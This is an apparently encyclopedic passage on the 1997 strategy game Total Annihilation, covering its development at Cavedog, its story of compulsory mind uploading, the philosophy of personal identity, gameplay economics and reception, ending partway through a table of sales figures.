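# Total Annihilation (1997): a war over the compulsory transfer of minds into machines

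## The game, its makers and the sources of its story

*Total Annihilation* is a science-fiction strategy game for personal computers. Cavedog Entertainment, a small studio near Seattle, released it in September 1997. Chris Taylor designed it and led the programming, Clayton Kauzlaric directed the art, and Jeremy Soule wrote the orchestral score. In its story, a galactic government, the Core, finds a way to copy human minds into machines and orders every citizen to undergo the procedure, which the game calls patterning. Those who refuse flee to the edge of the galaxy and become the Arm. The two sides then fight for four thousand years, ruining the galaxy and nearly destroying each other.

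Total Annihilation is a real-time strategy game. The player looks down on a map, gathers resources, spends them on a base with factories, and sends the machines the factories build to destroy the enemy's base. Players don't take turns as they do in chess, so the opponent, whether a person or the computer, keeps mining, building and attacking while the player thinks. TA RTS Guide's *What is this Total Annihilation RTS game all about?*, an introduction by a fan, describes this as each player in effect taking a turn whenever they like. A slow player can therefore lose despite having the better plan, and much of the skill lies in dividing one's attention, for example when ordering a new factory at one end of the map while tanks come under fire at the other. By the guide's estimate, a match lasts ten to fifteen minutes on a small map and up to two hours on a large one.

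People can play such games against each other in single matches, which need no story, or alone through a campaign, a fixed series of missions with a plot. *Total Annihilation* has two 25-mission campaigns, one for each side. Someone who only played against other people could spend years with the game and know little more about the Core and the Arm than their names and what their machines look like.

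### From a resignation to a release

Taylor had worked for eight years at a studio in Burnaby, British Columbia, which the publisher Electronic Arts bought during that time. His first title there was the baseball game *HardBall II*. *Dune II*, an early real-time strategy game from Westwood Studios, drew him to strategy, and he followed the development of Westwood's next one, *Command & Conquer* (1995), almost obsessively. His accounts of what led to his resignation differ. In GamesTM's *Behind the Scenes*, a feature from about fifteen years after the release, he travels to Las Vegas to see the new game at the CES trade show. In Shacknews' *Chris Taylor Interview*, he sees it at E3 and decides to leave once he has a copy to play.

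He then rang Shelley Day, who had produced *HardBall II*. She and Ron Gilbert, the designer of the adventure game *Monkey Island*, had since founded Humongous Entertainment, a maker of children's games, and Gilbert wanted to make games for older players too. Taylor met them for dinner in Vancouver. He told Shacknews that he described turrets that would rotate independently, barrels that would recoil with a burst of flame, and a battlefield on which everything would move in three dimensions with no pre-drawn images. In his account of the pitch, he doesn't mention people being turned into machines or a cause for the war. Gilbert invited him to come and build the game.

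Humongous sold this and other games for an older audience under the Cavedog label. Taylor places Cavedog's founding in "mid to late 96", while other histories give 1995. GamesTM dates his first prototype of the game to the autumn of 1995, so development was under way by 1996. That year he recruited Jon Mavor to write the graphics engine, which had to draw hundreds of three-dimensional machines without the help of a graphics card.

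In July 1996 the New York publisher GT Interactive bought Humongous. Neither Taylor nor Kauzlaric, who told the story of the game's making ten years later on the blog Ton of Clay, had any warning of the sale. GT had bought the makers of *Putt-Putt* and *Freddi Fish* and was only dimly aware that someone there was working on a war game. But the game suited GT, which had become the third-largest publisher in the business by distributing *Doom*, *Quake* and *Duke Nukem*. After a demonstration about a month later, the project went ahead with firmer funding and the promise of wider distribution. The fine print of a magazine advertisement (Humongous Entertainment, 1997) lists the Humongous division as creator and publisher and GT Interactive as distributor.

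In PC Gamer's *The making of Total Annihilation*, Taylor remembers development taking 20 months, seven days a week. Kauzlaric writes that the team made most of the code and content in less than a year, after a long preparatory phase in which a few people settled the game's tools and look. The two figures are compatible because full production began only in the autumn of 1996. Taylor told GamesTM that the game cost "a little over a million bucks" when most other games cost at least five times as much. He also recalled twelve-hour days and said the game was unfinished when it shipped and needed six months of patches.

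### Why the story is mostly text

*Command & Conquer* told its story in filmed scenes, with actors briefing the player between missions. Cavedog could not afford anything similar. In the GamesTM feature, Taylor regrets that the budget "never allowed for any CG [computer-generated] movies", which he thinks would have made the plot clearer. Instead, the player gets a written introduction before each mission, and the printed manual gives the longer history of the war.

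Taylor's remark needs a small correction, because the game does contain some film. In Ton of Clay's *TA-ncient History #7* (2006), Kauzlaric says the artists had to produce a short opening sequence, two victory sequences, and a set of still pictures that reward the player for completing a mission. They did not get "our giant CG intro movie with dancing clones". For the stills, the modellers built one in every four or five of the game's machines in finer detail. The illustrator Jarrett Holderby placed each one in a landscape made with an inexpensive terrain program, then painted in the smoke and grit by hand. The stills show what the war looks like, but they have no characters or dialogue and could hardly have explained why anyone was fighting.

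A handful of people made the opening film with cheap software, building it around one long backward movement of the camera through a battle. Ton of Clay's *TA-ncient History #8* (2006) recounts how Cavedog showed the film at E3 in Atlanta in 1997, before anyone had recorded the narration, so visitors to the booth read the introduction on the screen. In the finished game, a narrator speaks over the battle for about as long as it takes to read a paragraph aloud, and for most players this narration was the whole story.

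Money explains the missing scenes, but I doubt it explains everything about how thin the plot is, since a written plot costs very little.

The team was also short of time. In a comment under Ton of Clay's *TA-ncient History #5* (2006), Kauzlaric describes them working around the clock "just to get the bare minimum done". Taylor was also more interested in how the game played than in its story. In PC Gamer's *Chris Taylor*, an interview about designing for oneself, he says he wanted units that can shoot while they move, real physics, and battles that follow from general rules instead of scripts. The advertising also emphasized play, promoting the game's high ground, giant cannons and tanks that drive under water. Kauzlaric calls the plot, which the team had settled by the autumn of 1996, "our excuse for a story", and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Total Annihilation* entry calls the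 story development "somewhat thin".

### Asimov and Heinlein, or Banks and Egan

In one of two accounts of what the team had been reading, Taylor told GamesTM that he planned a science-fiction plot from the start and was "a big fan of classic Science Fiction such as Asimov and Heinlein". He named no particular book. Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories may have contributed to the setting. They have a galactic empire with a metal-covered capital near the centre of the galaxy, and a small settlement at the rim that outlives the empire. The Core's home world is also covered in metal, and its enemies are at the galaxy's edge. Robert Heinlein wrote about colonists in revolt and soldiers in powered armour. But neither writer is an obvious source for a war over the copying of minds.

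Kauzlaric published a blog post titled "The Non-Story Story" on 14 September 2006. According to later summaries of the post, *Feersum Endjinn* by Iain M. Banks and *Permutation City* by Greg Egan inspired the game's backstory. This claim is second-hand, but the dates are consistent with it, since both novels came out in 1994, a year before Taylor's prototype. In Banks's novel, set on a far-future Earth, people live a fixed number of lives, and then their minds continue inside a vast data network called the Crypt. Egan's novel is about Copies, which are software versions of scanned human beings, and a man who offers the rich ones a simulated world that he believes will outlast every computer.

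These accounts need not conflict. GamesTM treats the plot as Taylor's, but Kauzlaric writes of "the universe I wanted to portray", which suggests that the art director shaped much of the setting. Taylor may well have contributed the galactic war and Kauzlaric the stored minds. But neither novel centers on a government that forces its citizens into machines. The compulsion, which starts the war, seems to be the team's own idea, or at least nobody has named a source for it.

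### What "Core" means

The simplest reading of the names Core and Arm is astronomical. A galaxy like ours has a dense core and spiral arms, and in the game the government rules from the settled centre while the rebels hold out in the remote regions. The TA RTS Guide gives this reading, with clones spread along a spiral arm and a metallic empire at the galactic core. A fan's guide is not a strong authority, but the reading fits the plot and explains both names.

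A second explanation, from reports of the same "Non-Story Story" post, is that "Core" comes from "The Corporation". If the reports are accurate, this explanation deserves weight because it comes from someone who was there when the team chose the name. It would explain the word's origin but not its meaning in the finished game, where the Core is a government and its opponents are called the Arm. A team that began with a corporation could easily have noticed the galactic pun and kept it.

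Readers are most likely to meet the third explanation, that CORE is short for "COnsciousness REpository". GamesTM states this without quoting Taylor. The game's page on Steam, an online shop, and Gamicus' *Total Annihilation*, a fan wiki page, also call the name a contraction of "Consciousness Repository", but they tell the backstory in nearly the same words, so they hardly count as separate sources. GamesTM gets some simpler facts wrong. Its summary box lists the game as a 1998 DOS title, but it came out for Windows in 1997. In 2005, years before the magazine's feature, volunteer encyclopedia editors were already asking whether a fan had made the phrase up.

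The manual may have encouraged the idea by printing the names in capitals, as CORE and ARM. But neither GamesTM nor Steam gives a phrase that ARM could stand for, and Steam derives "Arm" from the edges of the galaxy, so one name would be geographical and the other an abbreviation. The order of events is also a problem, because in Steam's summary the Core has already led humanity across most of the Milky Way when the breakthrough in copying minds arrives. The government would have been calling itself a repository of consciousness before it had any to store. The astronomical reading has the best support as the name's meaning within the game, and "The Corporation" is a plausible origin for the word.

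## Patterning: the compulsory transfer of minds into machines

### Three tellings of the same history

The *Total Annihilation User Manual*, as reissued by Infogrames, a French publisher that later owned the game, describes how the war began on a single page headed "The Galactic War". The galaxy is at peace under the Core, a governing body whose philosophy is the pursuit of scientific advancement. Then patterning, the transfer of minds into machines, is invented, and people no longer have to die. Patterning becomes mandatory for every citizen. Many don't want to give up their bodies, and others consider the procedure a "straightforward atrocity". They flee to the outer edges of the galaxy, where they hide and in time organize themselves as the Arm, and a "murderous war" begins.

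The manual gives no reason for the mandate, no penalty for refusing and no sign that anyone debated it. The sentence announcing the mandate is in the passive voice and doesn't name who issued it, though only the Core was in a position to. The manual describes it as paradoxical that the troubles started with science's greatest victory. This is less paradoxical given that patterning was made compulsory. Until then, people who merely wanted to keep their own bodies had nothing to fear from the invention, though people who thought patterning an atrocity might have fought a voluntary programme too.

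The read-me file for Cavedog's demo of the game has the same history in slightly different words. Here too, some people regard patterning as an atrocity, but the Core has a reason for the mandate, which is to keep its citizens safe. Mod DB's *Rocky Lakes*, the page for a fan-made map, has a close variant of this text, in which the Core makes patterning compulsory for everyone "in order to ensure their safety". Since the galaxy was already peaceful, "safety" presumably means safety from illness, accident and old age. In this variant, some of the people who don't want to lose their bodies call patterning an atrocity, whereas in the manual those who call it that seem to be a separate group. Neither side ever officially declares war.

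The narration over the opening film is shorter still. It describes "a conflict over the transfer of consciousness from flesh to machines", which has grown into a war that has ruined a million worlds, but it doesn't mention a mandate. A player who skipped the manual would not have known that one side had made the transfer compulsory, and could just as easily have supposed that the Arm started the conflict by trying to forbid it.

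### What later summaries add

Anyone who looks the game up today will find a fuller story. In the version on Steam, a "central body of humans and artificial intelligences" rules the galaxy and imposes patterning "as a public health measure". Gamicus uses both phrases, with a footnote that leads only to another online encyclopedia. Both also appear on the Let's Play Archive, a site where players narrate their way through games, in a summary the writer admits to copying from a volunteer-run encyclopedia out of laziness. GamesTM quotes "public health measure" without naming a source. The phrase probably spread by copying, and none of these pages traces it to the game.

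"Public health" is a fair guess at what the demo means by safety, but the term implies that people who refused patterning endangered others. Governments usually defend compulsory health measures on those grounds, as with infectious diseases. Nothing in the manual or the demo suggests that unpatterned people endangered anyone.

The artificial intelligences are harder to reconcile with the game. In the manual the Core is simply "a galactic governing body", but late in the Arm campaign the player learns that Central Consciousness now runs it. The mission text, reproduced on StrategyWiki, a volunteer-written collection of game guides, describes Central Consciousness as "a conglomeration of the minds of millions of individuals", selected for their knowledge in various fields. Its main job is to administer the Core's empire. It occupies a computer that covers most of a continent and is too big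 to attack directly, so the Arm's Commander has to fight through to the dome above its control centre and stand on top.

The millions of merged minds came from people, though one could still call the merger an artificial intelligence. The mission is evidence against the idea that an artificial intelligence sat in the original government, but not proof, because it takes place about four thousand years after the mandate.

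TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, has the most elaborate version. The government follows the will of a majority of its citizens, moves towards universal patterning, and stores a copy of every patterned mind on a world called Paradise. A small group of soldiers rebels. The stored minds then form Central Consciousness, which takes over the government and makes patterning compulsory. This plot is better than the manual's because it explains who issued the mandate and how a benevolent state came to impose it, but the manual has no majority and no soldiers' revolt. In the manual, "many" people refuse, and "paradise" describes the whole galaxy. In the mission text, someone also selects minds for their abilities, which doesn't sound like the stored minds of an entire population organizing themselves.

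The Total Annihilation Wiki, a fan site, says the Core announces that it will obliterate anyone who refuses patterning, a threat that isn't in the manual. In the manual the refusers flee and hide, but they may have feared forced patterning rather than execution. The difference affects how one judges the Core, because a state that forces people to be patterned may sincerely believe it is saving them, but killing those who refuse defeats that purpose, which was the only good reason for the mandate.

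Of these additions, only the public health measure has a basis in the game itself, and its only basis there is the word "safety" in the demo. The ruling artificial intelligences, the majority in favour and the death sentence do not appear in the manual, the demo, the narration or the mission about Central Consciousness.

In the manual, the minds in the Core's war machines come from its finest human soldiers, and the rebels are the people who stayed in their bodies. The Cutting Room Floor, a wiki about unused material in games, departs further from the manual by describing the Core as "self-replicating robots" at war with a civilization of human clones, which would make *Total Annihilation* a story of machines turning on humanity. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is closer to the manual, with a Core that wants "to enforce human immortality" and an Arm that insists on staying organic.

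### Transfer or copy

In consecutive sentences, the manual describes patterning as allowing the "transfer of human consciousness" and as an "electronic duplication of brain matrices". Duplication would leave the original mind in place, whereas a transfer would not. However, a computer usually moves a file from one disk to another by writing a copy and then erasing the original. Patterning may be a transfer in the same sense, in which case someone has to erase the original person after the copy is made.

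During the war the Core duplicates its best fighters thousands of times, so the process must be able to copy a mind, not only move it. Real science is far from running a copy of a human mind. The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, mapped the wiring of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain.

The manual doesn't describe the patterning procedure, so the following example is only an illustration. Suppose a citizen called Mara undergoes patterning. A scanner records the structure of her brain and destroys the brain as it works. A machine then starts up with the recording. It remembers lying down on the table and reports that it is Mara and feels fine, and her family may well believe it.

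If the scan were harmless, the machine would start up as before, but Mara would also get off the table and ask when the procedure was going to begin. A technician would explain that it was already over, that she was now immortal and in the next room, and that the law required him to dispose of the body. This would hardly reassure her. Yet the machine is the same in both versions, and her body comes to the same end. In the second version, this happens a few minutes later, while she is awake and able to object.

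In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit develops a theory of survival from cases much like this one. In the first, a scanner records and destroys a traveller's body, then sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds a replica. In the second, an improved scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth and able to talk to his replica, but damages his heart so that he will die within days. The traveller and the replica can't be the same person, since there are two of them. Parfit concludes that we should care whether someone in the future has our memories, intentions and character, and has them because we had them first, rather than whether that person is us. He thinks it makes little difference whether a brain or a machine carries them forward. The dying traveller should therefore regard having a replica as about as good as ordinary survival. If Parfit is right, the Core can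 defend patterning without claiming that it literally moves a mind into a machine.

Mara, on the table, has the best reply. She is about to lose every experience she would otherwise have had, and a good life for the machine next door won't give her any of them. Parfit would answer that she wants a special fact about identity which doesn't exist, and that ordinary life never gave her more than continuity of memory and character. But ordinary life also gave her a living brain that lasted from one day to the next, and it isn't obvious that she is confused in wanting that brain to go on.

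In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers sets out the case that the copy is someone new. He imagines a harmless scan of himself, which leaves two people, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave is the original, so DigiDave must be somebody else. If the scan destroyed BioDave, DigiDave would still be somebody else, and Dave would be dead.

Chalmers also gives the best reply to this argument. He imagines surgeons replacing one percent of a brain each month with circuits that do the same work, until nothing biological remains after a hundred months. It is hard to say in which month the patient would die. If the patient survives all hundred, it is hard to see why doing the same thing in an hour would be fatal. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, and he would choose it for himself, but he doesn't think this argument proves that a person would survive a fast,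 destructive upload.

Someone who thinks the copy is a new person can accept the slow case but reject the fast one, because in the slow case one mind keeps working throughout and there is never a second candidate for being the original person. On this view, the method would matter a great deal. The Core might have replaced its citizens' brains a little at a time, but the word "duplication" suggests that it didn't.

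All of this assumes that the machine is conscious, but it might talk exactly like Mara and feel nothing. Chalmers argues against this possibility with the same gradual replacement. Her experience would have to fade while she behaved normally and noticed no change, which he finds implausible. The manual assumes that consciousness transfers. However, TV Tropes quotes a passage, supposedly from the manual, that describes the Core's Commander as the mind of a military genius "patterned into a soulless killing machine". The Infogrames reissue lacks both this line and the glossary that TV Tropes describes, so the quotation may come from a fuller edition. If it is genuine, "soulless" was probably meant to sound menacing, not to deny that the Commander is conscious.

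### The case for the mandate and the case against it

If the machine is a different person and the Core discards the body, the mandate is mass killing. The killing would also be very hard to detect, because the new Mara remembers lying down and waking up, so she would sincerely report that she had survived whether or not the old Mara had died. A government that patterned its doubters and then interviewed them would hear from all of them that the procedure had worked. Letting the originals live would avoid the killing, but the refusers in the manual object to having to "toss their bodies aside", so losing the body seems to be part of the order.

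Even if Mara survives, the Core has taken her body against her will, and the manual doesn't mention any way to return to it. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that a government may compel people to prevent harm to others, but that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". The later phrase about public health gives the Core a justification of the kind Mill allowed, but the manual and demo contain no facts to support it.

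The Core's best argument for compulsory patterning is the number of deaths. The opening narration mentions a million worlds. If each had only a million inhabitants with eighty-year lifespans, more than twelve billion people would die every year. Refusing patterning also becomes irreversible at death. Courts in many countries will order a blood transfusion for a child whose parents refuse it on religious grounds, but let an adult refuse and die. A Core official could argue that patterning a refuser's child is no different, if patterning really does save the child.

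But most of this supports offering patterning rather than requiring it. The Core could have patterned volunteers at once and asked everyone else again when they were dying. This would miss people who died suddenly, though stored recordings, made with their permission, would cover many of them. That leaves the people who would refuse even on their deathbeds, and they have the clearest claim to be left alone.

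The Arm can object to compulsory patterning without proving that the copy is someone else. Suppose the Core is ninety percent sure that patterning preserves the person. Patterning presumably works the same way for everybody, so the remaining doubt is a one-in-ten chance that it kills everyone, rather than one citizen in ten, and afterwards nobody could tell. A voluntary programme carries the same doubt but endangers only the people who choose the risk. Even the Core had a reason to want some people to refuse, because some of humanity would then survive if the Core turned out to be wrong.

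This argument gives the Arm no right to stop anyone else from being patterned. Once the refusers reached the edge of the galaxy, they had escaped the mandate, and the citizens who wanted immortality could have it. The manual doesn't explain why the two sides went to war at that point, or who attacked first.

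## Copied soldiers, cloned soldiers and how the game plays

Both sides ended up mass-producing soldiers. The Core duplicated its best fighters by the thousand, and according to the *Total Annihilation User Manual*, the Arm, whose soldiers already wore high-powered combat suits, countered with cloning. An army that loses a brilliant tank driver may wait years for another, but the Core could have a thousand copies of him by the next battle. The Arm, a rebellion at the edge of the galaxy, could hardly have kept up through ordinary births.

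The Arm went to war so that people could keep the bodies they were born with, and it ironically ended up manufacturing bodies. It still isn't doing what it condemned, because a clone has a body and gets to keep it. A clone is also much less of a copy than a patterned mind is. Identical twins share their genes, and nobody thinks that one twin survives in the other. A clone of a dead soldier would have his genes but none of his memories, and would have to learn to shoot like anyone else, whereas a Core duplicate already knows how and remembers learning.

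The Arm, by cloning its soldiers, may be doing something worse than the Core. If a Core soldier volunteers to fight and to be copied, a thousand machines remember volunteering. A clone has no such memory, and exists because an army was short of troops. This difference favours the Core only if its original soldiers did volunteer, which is doubtful in a state that made patterning compulsory. A copy who changes his mind after ten battles also has no obvious way to resign.

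The manual has one short sentence about the Arm's cloning and nothing about what the clones remember. If they came out of the tank ready to fight, their skill would have to come from somebody else's brain, and the Arm would ironically be duplicating minds too, only into flesh. The story doesn't need this, because a war of four thousand years leaves plenty of time to raise and train clones normally.

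### From one Commander to an army

Many missions begin with a Commander, the one machine that can both fight and build. He extracts metal from the ground and collects energy, usually from the sun, and everything else in the game comes from those two resources. The manual uses the second Arm mission as a lesson. The Commander builds a solar collector, then a metal extractor on one of three silver deposits. He adds a second collector and a second extractor, with a laser tower next to it because enemy patrols wander in. After another collector and extractor, he builds a laboratory for Kbots, the game's walking machines. The player orders four of each of the Arm's four basic fighting types and sends all sixteen across a river to destroy the Core's laboratory. Building the sixteen takes 1,796 metal and 16,268 energy, by the manual's figures.

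Construction uses resources gradually. In the Let's Play Archive's example, a machine that needs 100 metal and takes ten ticks of the game's clock to build uses 10 metal per tick. If only 5 are coming in, it takes twice as long. A player can therefore start far more construction than the incoming resources can support, but all of it then slows down. Running out of energy is worse than running out of metal, because radar, many weapons and the metal extractors need energy.

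Builders can also reclaim things by breaking them down for materials. Rocks and wrecked machines give metal, and trees, shrubs and moss give energy. In the third Arm mission, still on the Arm's green home world, the manual advises a player who is running low to reclaim the trees, so the side defending natural life also consumes it for energy. Wrecks can be worth more than a working mine. *Total Annihilation Mission Spoilers*, Hampton's guide to winning all fifty missions, reports several wrecks worth over 4,000 metal each on a moon called Dump. Each holds enough metal for 75 of the Arm's basic infantry.

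That infantry machine, the Peewee, takes 53 metal and 697 energy to build. A building called a metal maker, which takes no metal to build, turns 60 energy into 1 metal. A player with no mine can therefore make the 53 metal from 3,180 energy, which brings the total for a Peewee to 3,877 energy. A solar collector produces 20 energy per interval, so one collector generates enough for a Peewee in 194 intervals. Three collectors keep one metal maker running, and a fourth more than covers the remaining energy. Assuming that the manual's production figures all cover the same interval, these five buildings supply enough for a new Peewee every 53 intervals.

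Players treat soldiers as expendable. For one defensive mission, Hampton recommends building Peewees as fast as possible as lookouts, with extras to replace the ones that die. StrategyWiki's *Total Annihilation/Empyrrean's Final Stand* (2009), a guide to the last Core mission, describes surplus machines as "extra scrap to throw against the enemy".

The player can't build a second Commander. He carries a gun that disintegrates its target, he alone can capture enemy machines and buildings, and losing him often means losing the game. Having only one Commander makes little sense in the story for the Core, which duplicates its best fighters by the thousand and ought to copy a Commander's mind first. The rule makes more sense as game design, since it gives each player a unit to protect, like the king in chess.

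### Two nearly identical armies

The manual lists a price for almost every machine and building, and the two sides' prices are very close.

| | Arm: metal / energy | Core: metal / energy |
|---|---|---|
| Kbot lab | 705 / 1,130 | 680 / 1,250 |
| Construction Kbot | 120 / 2,410 | 130 / 2,540 |
| Infantry Kbot (Peewee, A.K.) | 53 / 697 | 56 / 696 |
| Scout plane (Peeper, Fink) | 40 / 1,475 | 36 / 1,369 |
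| Battleship (Millenium, Warlord) | 4,404 / 20,731 | 4,181 / 19,741 |

If all the metal is made from energy, the Core's A.K. costs 4,056 energy, less than five percent more than the Arm's Peewee. The listed prices of the amphibious tanks differ far more, at 831 metal for the Arm's Triton and 295 for the Core's Crock. The Triton's price may be a misprint, though, because it matches that of the Core's torpedo launcher, listed a few pages earlier, in both metal and energy.

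According to a note to new players in the manual, neither side has a "clear-cut advantage" and every unit has an enemy equivalent. The second claim is slightly overstated, since the same manual calls the Arm's Spider, which climbs any slope and paralyses its targets, "a unique unit in the game". The Core's machines are also generally slightly better armoured and slower. Still, a player who has learned one army can play the other almost at once.

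None of these differences comes from what the war is about. As the Total Annihilation Wiki notes, no unit in the game suffers from fatigue or low morale. A person in a combat suit would, though a mind in a machine might not. An Arm laboratory makes soldiers from metal and energy, exactly as a Core laboratory does, and never has to wait for a pilot, even though an army of clones ought to run short of them. The rules fit the Core quite well, because copying a recorded mind might take almost no resources. They fit the Arm less well, because they cover building the suit but not producing the clone who wears it.

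The game's rule for veterans fits neither side's story. A machine with more than five kills becomes a veteran and fights slightly better, and it improves slightly again with every five kills after that. When a veteran dies, its experience is lost. A Core player can't send a veteran's mind back to the laboratory and build the next hundred machines from it, although this is how the Core is supposed to have fought the war. Every new A.K. starts as a beginner.

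### The mind inside a captured machine

When a Commander captures an enemy machine, the machine changes sides at once and obeys its new owner for the rest of the battle. A larger or more heavily armoured target takes longer to capture. The manual doesn't explain what happens to the soldier inside.

A captured machine keeps its abilities. Hampton recommends that the Arm's Commander capture a Core construction Kbot on the moon Dump, because it can build aircraft that the Arm can't otherwise make there. If the skill was in the Kbot's patterned mind, that mind is still there and the Arm has changed its loyalty by force, which in the story's terms is enslaving a person. If the skill was in the machine's own programming, the Arm may have kept the machine and erased the mind, which would be killing a person.

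The Core campaign comes closest to making capture part of the story. In its eleventh mission, the Core's Commander has to capture a Zeus, an Arm Kbot with a lightning gun. In the twelfth, "A Traitor Leads The Way", the player has to bring this Zeus to a gate that leads to other worlds. The player took the Zeus by force after destroying the base around it, although "traitor" suggests that somebody inside changed sides. Two missions later, the Core captures an Arm base and can build Arm Peewees there. The designers probably just wanted to let players use the other side's units, but within the story the Core may have begun cloning people, or it may be putting patterned minds into Arm suits.

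### The two campaigns

Each campaign begins with an attack on the player's home world. In the Total Annihilation Wiki's summary, the Arm's campaign starts with the Core invading the green world of Empyrrean after luring the Arm's Commander to another planet. A few surviving soldiers fight their way to a Galactic Gate, a device for instant travel between worlds, so that he can return. The Core's campaign starts on metal-covered Core Prime, where Arm raiders have shut down what may be the last Core Commander during maintenance. A small force has to reach and reactivate him. Each Commander clears out the invaders, then attacks through the enemy's gates.

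The war moves from planet to planet through gates. The player captures one, steps through, and has to build a new base from nothing. The Arm crosses the seas of Thalassean and the lava of Barathrum on its way to Core Prime, and the Core passes through Barathrum and several ocean worlds before it reaches Empyrrean. Many of these missions require the Commander to take the gate intact, and Hampton repeatedly warns players to stop their own troops from shooting it. Conditions on each planet also affect the fighting. Players can put an extractor anywhere on metal ground, windmills are useless without wind, and bombs travel unusually far on a low-gravity moon.

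The mission titles make the enemy sound like dirt or disease. The Core's missions include "Vermin", "The Cleansing Begins" and "The Purgation of Aqueous Minor", and one of the Arm's is "CORE Contamination". By this stage the Core seems to have given up on making everyone immortal. Its objectives in Hampton's guide are to seize gates, mines and weapons and to destroy whatever belongs to the Arm. The player never has to bring anybody back for patterning.

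The Core's Commander reaches Empyrrean in the twenty-second mission. In the twenty-fifth and final mission, he starts with five Kbots and must destroy everything the Arm has left, including the Arm's Commander, who according to Hampton is hiding among some trees. The Arm's campaign ends with five missions on Core Prime. One is a battle for "Coordinate 6551:447" and another is the crossing of "Aqueous Body 397", so the Core apparently numbers its places instead of naming them. In the last mission, "CORE PRIME Apocalypse. Free at Last!", the player destroys the remaining Core forces, including their Commander, and walks the Arm's Commander onto the Core's emblem on top of its command dome.

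The mission before that gives the game's best view of how the Core lives. Its target is Central Consciousness, the merged minds that administer the empire. According to the Total Annihilation Wiki, their computer is far below the surface, but the game's narration, reproduced on StrategyWiki, places it on the ground.

The Core apparently uses as many minds as a job requires. It copies one good soldier into thousands and merges millions of experts into a single administrator. Neither process lets a person go on living one ordinary life in a sturdier body, which is presumably what the citizens hoped for when patterning was new. The mission text mentions a garrison and a Central Plaza, but no citizens living there.

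Accounts differ over what the Arm does to Central Consciousness. The briefing orders the Commander to take the dome so that the Arm can "control" it, and the Total Annihilation Wiki also says the Arm seizes control, but Altered Gamer's *Total Annihilation: Core Contingency*, an overview of the expansion, says the Arm destroys it. The difference matters greatly if the merged minds are still people, because destroying them would kill millions, though the briefing treats them only as the enemy's headquarters.

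### The Core Contingency

The two endings can't both happen, and Cavedog chose between them in an expansion, *The Core Contingency*, released on 30 April 1998. In it, the Arm has won and has spent a hundred years rebuilding civilization when it hears rumours that the Core prepared a plan in case it lost. The Arm sends a Commander to investigate.

As rumoured, one Core Commander has survived in a distant system, with orders to find an ancient alien artefact. It could be modified into an Implosion Device, which would make the entire galaxy collapse. The Commander would sit inside the machine during the collapse, then step out unharmed and rebuild the Core. Each side has twelve missions. In one of the Arm's briefings, on StrategyWiki, its forces have chased the Core to a last fortress on the earthquake-ridden planet Temblor, but they fear that the Core Commander has already left. If he and the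 artefact, called the beacon in the briefing, aren't there, they must be on the planet Gelidus. A twenty-fifth mission, "Krogoth Encounter", takes place during the original war, with the Arm fighting enormous experimental Kbots on Core Prime.

The plan depends on the Core's way of making soldiers. A patterned mind can be copied into as many machines as are available, so one survivor could repopulate a galaxy, which a lone human could not do. The plot summary doesn't mention any other stored minds inside the device. If there are none, the new Core would consist entirely of copies of one officer, and everyone else the old Core had made immortal would be dead.

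## Reception, sales and influence

### Reviews and prizes

Critics liked *Total Annihilation* very much. Its average review score is 86 out of 100 on Metacritic and was 89% on GameRankings. On MobyGames, it averages 90% from 27 critics and 3.9 out of 5 from 107 players. In December 1997, the American magazine Next Generation gave it four stars out of five, and its reviewer expected it to "reign as king of the realtime strategies, at least for now".

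The terrain impressed several reviewers. In 1997, GamesFirst's critic complained that terrain rarely mattered in similar games, and liked that hills in *Total Annihilation* could hide an army and valleys suited an ambush. In a comment under Wayward Strategy's *The Early Genius of Total Annihilation, and the Sleeping Giant Chris Taylor*, a reader explains that guns on a hill shoot further because the game simulates each shell's flight. In *StarCraft*, which Blizzard released in 1998, units firing uphill miss at random.

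People also liked the scale. The game had more than 150 kinds of machines and buildings. *Video Game History* (2011), a blogger's excerpt from a book, points out that players, unlike those in *Warcraft*, didn't have to build farms or houses before they could enlarge their armies. Each side was originally limited to 250 units, and a patch raised the limit to 500.

GameSpot's reviewer enjoyed having to decide when to risk the Commander in battle. Players soon came up with "Command Napping", in which they sent transport aircraft to pick up the enemy's Commander and drop him at the far edge of the map, where he could build nothing useful. "We never saw that coming," Taylor told PC Gamer, which reported that it could take dozens of aircraft to get one through.

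The music also won prizes. Soule wrote one set of tracks for building and another for battle, and Taylor told GamesTM that a simple algorithm chose between them by measuring how much was happening on screen. GamesFirst's critic compared the battle music to John Williams's, but warned that players would tire of it after 25 missions.

GameSpot and GamesFirst faulted the short manual and the lack of a tutorial. GamePro's reviewer found that players had to supervise their own machines closely. Taylor had seen war documentaries in which ruined tanks blocked the roads, and he wanted wrecks to do the same in his game. Next Generation's reviewer couldn't finish the first Core mission or wake the Core's Commander because wrecks had blocked a ramp and nothing could clear them.

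Critics disagreed about the computer opponents. GamesFirst's reviewer found them aggressive and smart, while the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry calls them "not very challenging". A player on MobyGames complained in 2007 that the computer would build twenty battleships in a tiny puddle, and missile silos without any missiles. At release, a bug made the computer march its Commander into battle almost immediately, and GameSpot's reviewer found that most skirmishes (single battles outside the campaign) were over in minutes. The disagreement may come partly from the type of game, because the computer has to build a base from nothing in a skirmish but starts with one in many campaign missions.

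GameSpot named *Total Annihilation* its Game of the Year for 1997 and also gave it awards for strategy, multiplayer and music. A fan-kept list, *Total Annihilation's Many Gaming Awards*, includes honours from Hungary, Russia and France, as well as Happy Puppy's Golden Fire Hydrant Award. The game was a finalist for best PC strategy game at the first Interactive Achievement Awards, but *StarCraft* and *Age of Empires* shared the prize.

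In 2004 the website GameSpy ranked *Total Annihilation* first among real-time strategy games, with *StarCraft* second. One fan announced the result on a message board under the title *Finally, the recognition it deserves (TA)*. Neruz, who narrated a complete playthrough for the Let's Play Archive, also admires the game but thinks *StarCraft* "pretty much sealed the coffin" with better gameplay and a better story.

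### How many copies it sold

The published sales figures range from 83,900 to 1.5 million, largely because they count different things.

| Copies | Period | Who gave the figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 250,000 | To the end of October 1997 | Cavedog | Copies shipped to shops worldwide |
| 83,900 | To the end of 1997 | PC Data, a market research firm | Copies customers bought in the United States |
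| Almost 500,000 | First four or five months | Chris Taylor, from memory | "Units" sold, with no region given |
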